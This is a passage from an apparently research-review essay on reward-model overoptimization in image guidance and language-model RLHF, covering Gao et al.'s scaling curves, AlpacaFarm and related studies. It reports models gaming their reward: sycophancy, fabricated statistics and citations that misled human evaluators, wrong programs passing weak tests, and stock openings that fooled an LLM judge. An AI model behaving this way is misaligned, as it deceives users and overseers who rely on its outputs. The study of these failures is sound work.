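One CLIP model guided the pictures and another scored them, so adversarial examples can explain the high scores only if both models shared the relevant errors. The scoring model was a public version trained on clean images, while the guiding model was larger and was trained on noisy images and partly different data. They could have shared these errors, since their designs and data overlapped.

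Another possibility is that both networks correctly measured something other than what people wanted. CLIP is trained to pick the right caption for a picture from a large batch. A picture crammed with cues for its caption would make this easy, even if it looked unnatural. The ratings show that the CLIP score was misleading, but not whether the cause was a network's quirks or a badly chosen objective.

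### Maximizing a scorer with and without a prior

All the methods so far use a generator at every step. Removing it leaves gradient ascent, in which a program starts from a photograph or noise and repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction raises the classifier's output. DeepDream did this with a classifier's internal activations rather than its output. Without the generator, the formula *p*(*x*) · *p*(*c*|*x*)^*w* loses the factor *p*(*x*), so there is no penalty for images that look unlike any real photograph.

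*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares what happens when different classifiers' gradients are used to push clean images toward a requested class. An ordinary classifier's gradients filled the images with adversarial noise. Gradients from a classifier trained to resist adversarial inputs added less noise and more features of the requested class.

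Dhariwal and Nichol also tried to concentrate a generator's samples on more probable images without a classifier, by scaling down the random noise in sampling or by adjusting the generator's predictions. Even a slight change made the pictures smooth and blurry, with low precision and low recall. These results agree with Cannell's account of image generation, in which a prior and a scorer produce good pictures only when used together.

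But a prior doesn't necessarily protect the scorer. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack from earlier work that gives the generator and the classifier conflicting targets. Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public image generator, received a prompt for one class, such as a burger, while the gradients of an ordinary classifier, ResNet-50, steered the picture towards a randomly chosen class, such as a banana. The resulting pictures were coherent and barely different from those made without the classifier, but ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of them. Eight other classifiers misclassified between 26% and 35%, and some of those errors were presumably ordinary mistakes about generated pictures.

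Collins and colleagues suggest an explanation. The generator pulls the sample towards natural images, while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest image that the classifier would label "banana". Images that fool a classifier often lie extremely close to natural ones, so the sample can look natural and be labelled "banana" without containing a banana.

This was a deliberate attack, whereas in normal use the generator and the classifier have the same target class. Still, it confirms with images what the sphere example suggested, that an output can exploit a scorer without looking strange.

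To make the classifier harder to exploit, the researchers then averaged its outputs over several transformed copies of the picture before computing the gradient, because small adversarial patterns rarely survive changes such as rotation and cropping. Visible features of the target class became more common. They also steered the generator with prompts that named both classes. With ViT-H, the strongest classifier in the study, this full method produced visible artefacts when the target class was random, and the Inception Score was 15.3, compared with 31.9 when the target resembled the true class. The program increases the guidance strength after each failed attempt, so guidance is strongest when the classifier is difficult to fool. This is some evidence that guided pictures can leave the natural range even with a prior, although the pressure came from the conflicting prompts as well as the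 classifier.

### Whether classifier gradients mean anything

Standard methods train a classifier to assign correct probabilities but do not constrain the gradients of those probabilities. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* cites a proof that it is possible to alter a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its accuracy or training loss.

A classifier's probabilities can be accurate even when its gradient is wrong. Suppose its log-probability equals the correct value plus *a* · sin(*x*/*a*²). With *a* = 0.01, the error never exceeds 0.01, which is too small for any accuracy test to detect, but the error in the gradient reaches 1/*a*, or 100. Making *a* smaller improves the probabilities but makes the gradient worse.

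Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, construct classifiers of this kind, whose probabilities become almost perfect while the error in their gradients grows without limit. They also prove that if a classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities are, and its average KL divergence from them is ε², then the mean squared error of its gradient is at most about *d* · ε, where *d* is the number of dimensions. Apart from logarithmic factors, no better general bound is possible. Accuracy therefore improves guidance for smooth classifiers, but slowly, because halving this bound takes a fourfold reduction in the divergence. A 256×256 colour picture has 196,608 dimensions, so the guarantee may be weak for images of that size.

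Experiments also suggest that smoother classifier gradients make guidance more reliable. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) finds that ordinary classifiers are more prone to adversarial gradients than classifiers trained on noisy images, and links this to the smoother gradients of the noise-trained classifiers. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025), an ordinary classifier's gradients changed direction sharply from one step to the next and were uninformative for guidance, while a noise-trained classifier's gradients changed gradually.

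Classifiers can also provide useful gradients without noise training. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) reports that ordinary classifiers, suitably adjusted, consistently outperformed both noise-trained classifiers and classifier-free guidance on ImageNet. The noise-trained classifiers gave less reliable probabilities when the noise was heavy. Like the sports-ball result, the ordinary classifiers' performance suggests that they contain usable gradients that a naive method fails to extract.

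A meaningful gradient can also do harm, as in the earlier case of a perfect classifier that crowded samples towards the far edge of their class. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) reports a similar push away from the boundary between two classes in one-dimensional data, and also that different classifiers could send a sample along entirely different paths, even with the same generator and starting noise. Some of the deterioration at large weights may therefore come from exaggeration rather than from an exploited error.

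### The four signs in guided images

Guided images show the adversarial pattern only in part.

| Sign | Status | Main limitation of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The score rises while a held-out judge's rating falls | Suggested | People and CLIP ranked two methods in opposite orders, but CLIP guidance at its best weight still beat no guidance |
| Pictures leave the natural range | Shown without a prior, suggested with one | Precision rose with the guidance weight, and the clearest damage came from a deliberate attack |
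| The gain does not carry over to other scorers | Shown | Part of the gain did carry over to an equally good classifier |
| A more robust scorer reduces the damage | Suggested | Training on noise also teaches a classifier to handle unfamiliar inputs, so the benefit need not come from resistance to attack |

The best-supported sign of overoptimization is that gains in the guiding score fail to carry over to other measures, even when the pictures look normal. A comparison with language models should therefore include fluent, ordinary answers, since these could also exploit a reward model. Such answers would resemble guided images more than DeepDream images.

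## Measured curves of gold reward against KL divergence

The image experiments only suggest that a held-out judge's rating falls while the optimized score keeps climbing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the fullest direct measurements of this effect in language models. Gao also compared guidance with RLHF in the argument about faces.

### A reward model in place of people

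Measuring such a curve with human judges is expensive because every point on it needs many comparisons. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions, and its scores served as the gold reward. The experiment had five steps:

1. A GPT-3 model, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
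2. The gold model scored both answers, and the one with the higher score always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back 10% for validation.
3. Proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from the other 90,000.
4. Best-of-*n* or PPO optimized a model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty.
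5. The gold model scored the optimized answers.

The researchers shifted all scores so that the starting model's average was zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 therefore means an improvement of half a standard deviation.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gold reward first rose and then fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. This is a natural unit because, if scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, moving the whole distribution up by δ gives a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²) nats. The gain available from a perfect scorer therefore grows with the square root of the divergence.

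Each formula has two fitted constants, α and β. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak.

| | Best-of-*n* | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | *d*(α − β*d*) | *d*(α − β log *d*) |
| Slope | α − 2β*d* | α − β − β log *d* |
| Position of the peak | *d* = α/(2β) | *d* = exp(α/β − 1) |
| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| Return to zero | *d* = α/β | *d* = exp(α/β) |

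Suppose, with invented constants, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-*n*, and that α is 1 and β is 0.4 for reinforcement learning. The best-of-*n* gold reward peaks at 1.00 when *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 148 draws. It falls to 0.95 at 1,000 draws and 0.66 at 60,000, and returns to zero at 16 nats. The reinforcement learning gold reward peaks at about 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148 nats. The constants have different meanings in the two formulas, so the β values cannot be compared.

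The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small divergences, because its slope becomes infinite as *d* approaches zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and tried formulas with a finite slope at zero, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* computes the divergence for best-of-*n* as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The researchers chose their best-of-*n* formula for gold reward when they had data only up to *n* = 1,000, or about 5.9 nats. They then extended the experiment to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This prediction is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the original data, which many curves with a single hump would also fit. The reinforcement-learning formula also extrapolated from the early part of a run to the later part, but the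 researchers chose its form after seeing such data.

That expression is an upper bound, and the true divergence can be far smaller. In an example from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large *n* is. The expression is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the *n* draws, which should be true for most long answers. For prompts with short answers, the horizontal axis may overstate how far the model moved.

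A rise and fall is also just one of the four possible shapes mentioned earlier. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that if true reward is any bounded function of the proxy score, then true reward under best-of-*n* changes direction at most once as *n* grows. The theorem is too general. Suppose answers between the top 10% and the top 1% by proxy score are good, those between the top 1% and the top 0.01% are bad, and the very highest are good again. Best-of-*n* would improve up to a few dozen draws, get worse around a thousand, and recover around a hundred thousand. The conclusion holds for best-of-*n* if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises.

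### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies were harder to overoptimize. Both constants in the best-of-*n* formula changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use one α for all proxy sizes, with a β that shrank as the proxy grew. The peak in that formula depends exponentially on β, so small changes in β can change the peak substantially. In the invented example, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.32 moves the peak from 20 nats to 70 and raises its height by half.

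Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though the constants changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold reward, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. There was weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data.

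The size of the optimized model had little effect on overoptimization. A model with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger models.

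The KL penalty acted like early stopping. Training settled at a smaller KL divergence, but gold reward at any given divergence did not improve. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which slows the drift from the starting model even without a KL penalty.

### Noise and extrapolation

Gao and colleagues explain the two constants by two kinds of error. One is noise. If the proxy score equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed, then choosing answers with a high proxy score gives an average gold gain of

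gold gain = proxy gain · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the variance of the gold reward is three times that of the noise, three quarters of every gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. This kind of noise makes the gold curve less steep than the proxy curve but never makes it fall. The researchers therefore attribute the difference between the proxy curve's initial slope and α to noise.

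The other kind of error is failure outside the proxy's training range, which "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests is mostly responsible for β. Suppose longer answers are always better in the training data. The proxy learns to reward length, and optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. On this reading, β shrinks with proxy size because larger reward models extrapolate better. Periodic relabelling would also reduce only the β part of the loss, which experiments with fresh labels can test.

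This split between noise and training range is an interpretation, because the experiment did not vary the two separately. The curve's two fitted constants are not enough to determine what caused its shape.

### A law for the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up the question Gao and colleagues had answered least cleanly, how performance depends on the number of comparisons. Their law says that the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

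√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed.

Each half of the law comes from a limit. The researchers model the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. As explained above, a divergence of K nats can then raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). The other limit comes from the comparisons. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. If a fraction *p* of answers is relevant to a given prompt, the best possible choice is the best of about 2*p*M answers, which is about σ√(2 log(2*p*M)) above average. The lower of the two limits applies, so the divergence worth allowing grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

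The experiment resembles the 2022 one but uses newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, and the researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They applied best-of-*n* to 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 draws (a KL divergence of about 8 nats). They also reweighted the same answers using the exponential formula for the distribution that KL-penalized training aims for. They did not train any language model against the proxies.

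For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward across ten dataset sizes. A straight line in M explained 57.1%, and √M explained 80.3%. However, log M explained 99.0%, and the tests showed no clear difference between it and √(log M) for this proxy. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, the tests supported √(log M) over log M. With noisy labels, √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation.

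The data support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. As the number of comparisons M rises from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) increases by a factor of only about 1.4. The number of prompts also grew, because each prompt had 300 comparisons, and the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may therefore come from a wider range of prompts.

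The law levels off once K exceeds log M, whereas the 2022 formulas fall. The two do not contradict each other, because they describe different quantities. Aouad and colleagues fitted the highest gold reward that each proxy reached at any *n*, which leaves out everything past the peak. They plot whole curves for four dataset sizes and say that performance past the peak can plateau or degrade, but they fit no law to that part. In their proof that the limit is nearly attainable, the proxy gives each answer its expected gold reward given the comparisons. The average gold reward then equals the average proxy reward, which makes overoptimization impossible, but trained reward models have no such guarantee.

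Gold reward can still fall with current training methods. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters against a small reward model and scored it with a larger one. The gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of 27 nats under PPO and 39 nats under GRPO, a variant that compares each answer with others written for the same prompt. The gap between proxy and gold reward widened as the divergence grew.

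### Curves with human raters

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found the same pattern in human ratings two years before Gao's experiment. OpenAI researchers trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO with KL penalties of different sizes, and people compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

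The same experiments included ROUGE, a measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Best-of-*n* selection by ROUGE also improved summaries up to a point, but their quality peaked earlier and lower than with selection by the reward models. ROUGE is a fixed counting rule, with no learned weights and no adversarial examples of the kind found in image classifiers. Any measure that tracks quality over only part of its range can produce a rise and fall in human ratings, so this pattern alone does not show that optimization has found the quirks of a neural network.

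*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that human ratings were best with a KL penalty coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor with no penalty or a coefficient of 2. This fits the finding that the penalty acts like early stopping. A penalty helps if training would otherwise run past the peak, and stopping sooner might have helped as much.

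The most informative comparison between human and simulated judges is by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters and collected preferences on its answers to 10,000 instructions. They then optimized it with PPO, best-of-*n* and expert iteration, which trains a model on its own best-of-*n* answers. The measure of success was how often judges preferred the result to an OpenAI model's answer. They ran the whole procedure with three sources of judgement:

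- **Crowdworkers.** The win rate rose with the proxy reward and then fell.
- **A simulated crowd.** Thirteen differently prompted language models gave the preferences, and the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels at random. The win rate again rose and fell.
- **GPT-4 with a single prompt.** The win rate did not fall.

GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters about as often as another human did, so its judgements were not obviously worse, and they were more consistent. Dubois and colleagues suggest that human inconsistency degrades the reward model, which contributes to overoptimization. In a further test, randomly reversing labels also seemed to produce a fall on its own, though the effect was strongest when they also used the thirteen judges.

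This complicates the division between α and β, since here random label errors seem to have determined whether the curve turned down at all. They probably had this effect because a network trained on inconsistent labels learns a less accurate function, which can then have systematic errors where it has little data. Gold reward can also fall when the labels are consistent, as it did with Gao's gold model. The GPT-4 curve might also have turned down under stronger optimization.

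Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, study the start of the curve. They use summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. One person's ratings, or a model's, serve as the proxy, and the other people's ratings serve as the gold reward. Instead of training a model, they give texts with high proxy scores more weight. They prove that for small divergences the gain is approximately

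A√KL + B · KL

which is Gao's best-of-*n* formula with A for α and −B for β. They estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the gains on the rest. Including B reduced the prediction error by between 6% and 34%. But they checked the formula only up to 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 reaches about 0.19. Their result supports the shape of the curve near its start and leaves the fall untested.

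Their formula for B also shows that a curve can bend even when the scorer is perfect. If the proxy equals the gold reward exactly, B, in units of the scores' standard deviation, is one third of their skewness. B is then negative whenever the scores have a longer tail on the low side, as Aouad and colleagues found for the gold scores of all four prompts they examined. Optimizing against a perfect scorer never lowers the gold reward, so a flattening curve is much weaker evidence of overoptimization than a falling one.

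### KL divergence as a yardstick

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods optimize. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* to reach the same gold reward, and far more before it overoptimized. Under PPO without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Some of this divergence may be unrelated to the reward. A model that changes its style in ways the scorer ignores increases its divergence from the reference model without increasing its reward. A small, targeted change, however, can alter the model's behaviour a great deal.

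The curve of gold reward against KL divergence depends on the optimization method. When PPO and GRPO optimized the same proxy, gold reward peaked at KL divergences 12 nats apart. Choi and colleagues found that, at the same divergence, a model trained with a direct preference method gained about half as much reward as ideal reweighting, as measured by a second reward model. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the curves for best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning were much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

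Comparing text with images is even harder, because the image experiments report a guidance weight rather than a KL divergence. Under the formula shared by both methods, the divergence rises with the strength *w* at a rate of *w* times the variance of the score among the outputs at that strength. If a classifier already gives nearly every picture a probability close to 1, that variance is close to zero, and a larger weight should add almost no divergence. But guided samples can keep moving as the weight increases, as they did in the example of two separate classes and a perfect classifier. A guidance weight therefore can't be converted into nats without measuring the distribution the sampler actually produces.

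The vertical axes also measure different things. Gold reward averages the scores of individual answers, so a model can score well even if it gives every user the same excellent answer. FID, the image measure that improved and then worsened, penalizes a lack of variety as well as poor quality, so much of its worsening at high guidance weights has no counterpart in Gao's curves. Plotting human ratings of single images against the guiding classifier's score would give a closer comparison. Both fields have found that moderate optimization beats none and that too much worsens results on some measure, but the similar curves do not show a common cause.

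### What a gold model can show

Using a model as the judge gives every answer a known true score, keeps the labels free of noise, and lets researchers take enough measurements to fit a curve. Any disagreement between proxy and gold reward must come from the proxy's limited size, its limited data or its training. Gao's experiment therefore shows that an imperfectly learned scorer is enough to cause overoptimization, even when the labels are consistent and correct by definition.

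Gao and colleagues' experiment does not test what happens when human labels are wrong. If raters prefer confident mistakes to careful answers, a gold model trained on their choices will probably share the preference, and the gold reward will rise as the answers become more confidently mistaken. Gao and colleagues call this gap between labels and human intentions the main limitation of their work. They also note that reward models may make correlated errors. Their proxies and gold model all used the GPT-3 design, so an answer that exploited a shared weakness would have looked like an improvement.

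One of the paper's examples shows the gold model's limits. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a muddled explanation of potholes, which scored higher, at 0.55. One riddle does not invalidate an average over many prompts, but heavily optimized answers are unusual inputs for the gold model too, and its errors on them could make the measured curve too high or too low.

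AlpacaFarm reports a larger check, in which PPO training on a simulated crowd's labels raised the win rate from 37% to 47% according to simulated judges. Human raters gave the best such model a win rate of 43%, compared with 44% before this training. The simulation ranked training methods in nearly the same order as people did, but it was a poor guide to whether this model had improved.

The fall in gold reward does not depend on using a model as the judge. It also appears with crowdworkers, with Reddit summaries, and when answers are checked against a key. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-*n* accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as *n* grows. The reward model eventually selects wrong answers over right ones, which changes in taste or inconsistency among raters cannot explain. Open-ended writing has no answer key, so a falling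 curve alone cannot show whether the reward model made its own errors or accurately learned its raters' mistakes.

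## What overoptimized text looks like

The gold reward can fall for very different kinds of output. The model could be producing nonsense that only its reward model rates highly, a decent answer with far too many headings, or a fluent argument for a false conclusion. Nonsense would resemble a DeepDream picture. Extra headings and persuasive errors would instead suggest a problem with the reward model's training data or with how people labelled it. Researchers have reported all three, though at very different strengths of optimization.

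### Garbled summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* prints samples from a model that OpenAI trained far past the point where human ratings peaked. The model's summary of a Reddit post by a user who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Its summary of another user's post about a broken fridge and an idle landlord ended "please pls halp".

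Summaries of unrelated posts follow the same formula. Somebody behaves stubbornly, three question marks follow, the behaviour is "negatively effecting" something in two respects, and the writer demands a change, often with swearing. A "reasonable compromise offer" appears in summaries about a roommate, a landlord and an employee, so it was probably filler rather than a detail from all three posts. The researchers call the samples long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but note that they still give the rough gist. The landlord and the fridge, for example, are both still mentioned. Similarly, the original photograph often remains recognizable under the eyes and dogs in a DeepDream picture.

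The samples come from a model with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the reference model it started as. The summaries were meant to be under 48 tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write), so the divergence is more than 5 nats per token. This means a typical token was over 180 times as likely as it had been under the reference model. Best-of-*n* would need about 10¹⁰⁹ draws to reach the same divergence. Human ratings had already risen and fallen before this point, so a developer who watched them would have stopped much earlier.

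These summaries are clearly outside the range of natural text. We can't tell from human ratings alone whether a second reward model would also have given them high scores.

Overoptimized text can also be very short. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a large language model judged each answer by comparing it with a reference solution and returning yes or no. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the KL divergence surged. The model being trained had learned to write only a stock opening, such as an announcement that it would solve the problem step by step, and the judge kept accepting these answers.

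Here the exploit carried over to other scorers, but very unevenly. Zhao and colleagues gave a range of judges ten near-empty responses, consisting of stock openings, punctuation marks and a blank space. On one set of general questions, the judge from the collapsed run accepted them 51% of the time on average. Llama 3 70B, from a different developer, accepted 66%, GPT-4o 10%, and OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 4 less than 1% each. Because two model families share the weakness, it is not specific to one network's weights. However, these judges answer in words instead of outputting a score, so the result may not apply to ordinary reward models.

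### Too much of a good thing

Many reports of overoptimized text describe a milder problem, in which the answer is readable but overdoes a feature that normally accompanies quality. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, give length, markdown formatting, particular word sequences and emojis as examples. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add excessive politeness and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the facts). They suggest that training amplifies such features because producing them is easier than reasoning better.

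Length is the easiest of these to measure. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers made small edits that improved existing summaries. Other people and the reward models then chose between the original and edited versions.

| Judge | Preferred the improved version, all edits | Preferred it when the edit shortened the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | 84.1% | 76.4% |
| Largest reward model | 82.8% | 62.6% |

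Across all edits, the reward model picked the better summary almost as often as people did. When the better summary was shorter, the model was 14 percentage points less accurate than people. People also did worse on these edits, so they may have a weaker bias toward longer summaries.

Other figures from the same work suggest that much of the preference for length came from the labellers. For summaries of news articles, always picking the longer one matched the labellers' choice 62.4% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the largest reward model. Longer summaries can cover more of an article, so this preference is partly reasonable. Length explains about a third of the advantage that the largest model trained on human feedback had over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the feedback-trained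 model's summaries to human-written ones by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%.

The length bias is therefore partly a human preference that the reward model learned correctly and partly an error that it added. Any other reward model trained on the same comparisons should learn the preference too. A second network could easily learn the error as well, because it looks more like a crude rule of thumb than like the noise that fools an image classifier.

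Even a reward model that accurately predicts raters' preferences can lead to flattery if those raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them. As described earlier, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that optimization increases any property that correlates positively with the exponential weight. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, sycophantic or long.

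In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained language models for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. In a test with a gold reward model, the overoptimized outputs were often good, with only minor quirks such as excessive formatting. The researchers also trained against three leading reward models and showed people pairs of answers. People preferred the answer that the reward model had scored lower in only 18% to 24% of the pairs. These figures are rough because there were only 50 pairs per method, but they don't suggest a collapse into nonsense.

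An answer with too many headings still resembles natural text, and other reward models with similar training data would probably also give it a high score. Adversarial images fall well outside the range of natural images, and their high scores are less likely to carry over to other models. The claim about transfer rests more on reasoning than on direct tests.

### Wrong answers that convince people

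Wen and colleagues looked for a worse outcome, in which training makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate. They used two tasks with known correct answers:

- **Reading.** The model received a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The reward came from one of two reward models. One had learned from human judgements of such arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.
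- **Programming.** The model wrote a program. The reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for that problem and 0 otherwise.

The researchers optimized models with 7 billion parameters using PPO. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge the outputs, with higher pay for correct judgements. The readers had three minutes per question, and the student programmers had ten. In the table, the error rate is the share of judgements that were wrong, and the last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

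| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Human error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

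Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, readers ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models' arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence more believable. In one example, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

The programming result is especially useful for the comparison with images because the scorer was not a neural network. Wen and colleagues based the reward on two simple tests, after a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human judgements was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's judgements and 0.49 between true correctness and human judgements. The model learned to exploit people's habit of writing only a few simple tests, which the reward reproduced. After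 training, wrong programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote, even though those tests were not used in training.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) treats invented references as a similar case. Raters can't distinguish them from real ones without checking, and preference collection usually skips that step. The paper distinguishes this from strategic deception, in which a model deliberately reports something it doesn't believe. Training can reward persuasive errors even when the model has no intent to deceive.

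However, Wen's reading experiment has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on its code and describe the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given any of the story text, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Wen told them that this was deliberate, because the human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

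Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward increased. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the proxy reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which may also depend on the older language model or other details of the setup.

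They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model. They found in the programming code that about a third of the prompts were cut short. A tight limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read.

Wen's error rates still show that these answers misled people, but properly configured training might not produce such answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

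Unlike adversarial images, persuasive errors occur in fluent, ordinary text that appeals both to the scorer and to people who had no part in training. More human raters with the same three-minute limit would not expose the errors. Someone has to check the answer against the story or run harder tests.

### Searches for high-scoring bad text

Researchers have found text that behaves like an adversarial image, but mostly by looking for it. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that a target reward model rates above average and a second reward model rates very low. Against the three leading reward models, people preferred the lower-scored answer in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs, compared with about 20% after ordinary overoptimization. The weaknesses differed between reward models and included a tolerance for missing punctuation and for nonsense in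 the middle of a long text.

These exploits barely transferred to other reward models. Those found against Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model transferred weakly, and those found against Nvidia's 70- and 340-billion-parameter Nemotron models did not transfer from one to the other. The method partly guarantees this, because the searches against the Skywork model and the larger Nemotron used the smaller Nemotron as the second reward model and so selected text that it rated badly. The search against the smaller Nemotron is a fairer test because it used a different second model, and its exploits still failed on the larger Nemotron.

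Bukharin and colleagues also compared two reward models trained on the same data in different orders. The size of the models' disagreement had a correlation with gold reward of −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among answers from Adv-RM. Disagreement can therefore expose text produced by an adversarial search, but it is a poor guide to the quality of ordinary text.

When answers are very short, researchers can score every possible one instead of searching for the best. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) posed the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models, with vocabularies of about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, score every token as an answer. This is the closest text equivalent to Soares's request for the most face-like image, because no prior restricts the choice.

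The top-ranked tokens were sensible. One model's included "love", "wonder" and "hope", and another's included "freedom" and "opportunity". A stranger one was "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. The ten rankings were all positively correlated but differed a good deal. Two reward models built on different base models both ranked words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", among the worst answers. Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data. If so, the two models share an error that comes from the data, and it would carry over to other reward models.

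The set of one-word answers is too small to contain many adversarial examples, though. There are already at least 16 billion possible two-token answers, and far too many possible paragraphs to check them all.

### Why most failures stay readable

Part of the explanation may be that text is made of discrete tokens. A 256×256 colour picture has 196,608 values, and a program can change all of them slightly at once. If each value moves by 1/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice, and the score's gradient averages 0.01 per value, the changes together raise the score by about 7.7. The smallest change to a text replaces a whole token, which a reader can see.

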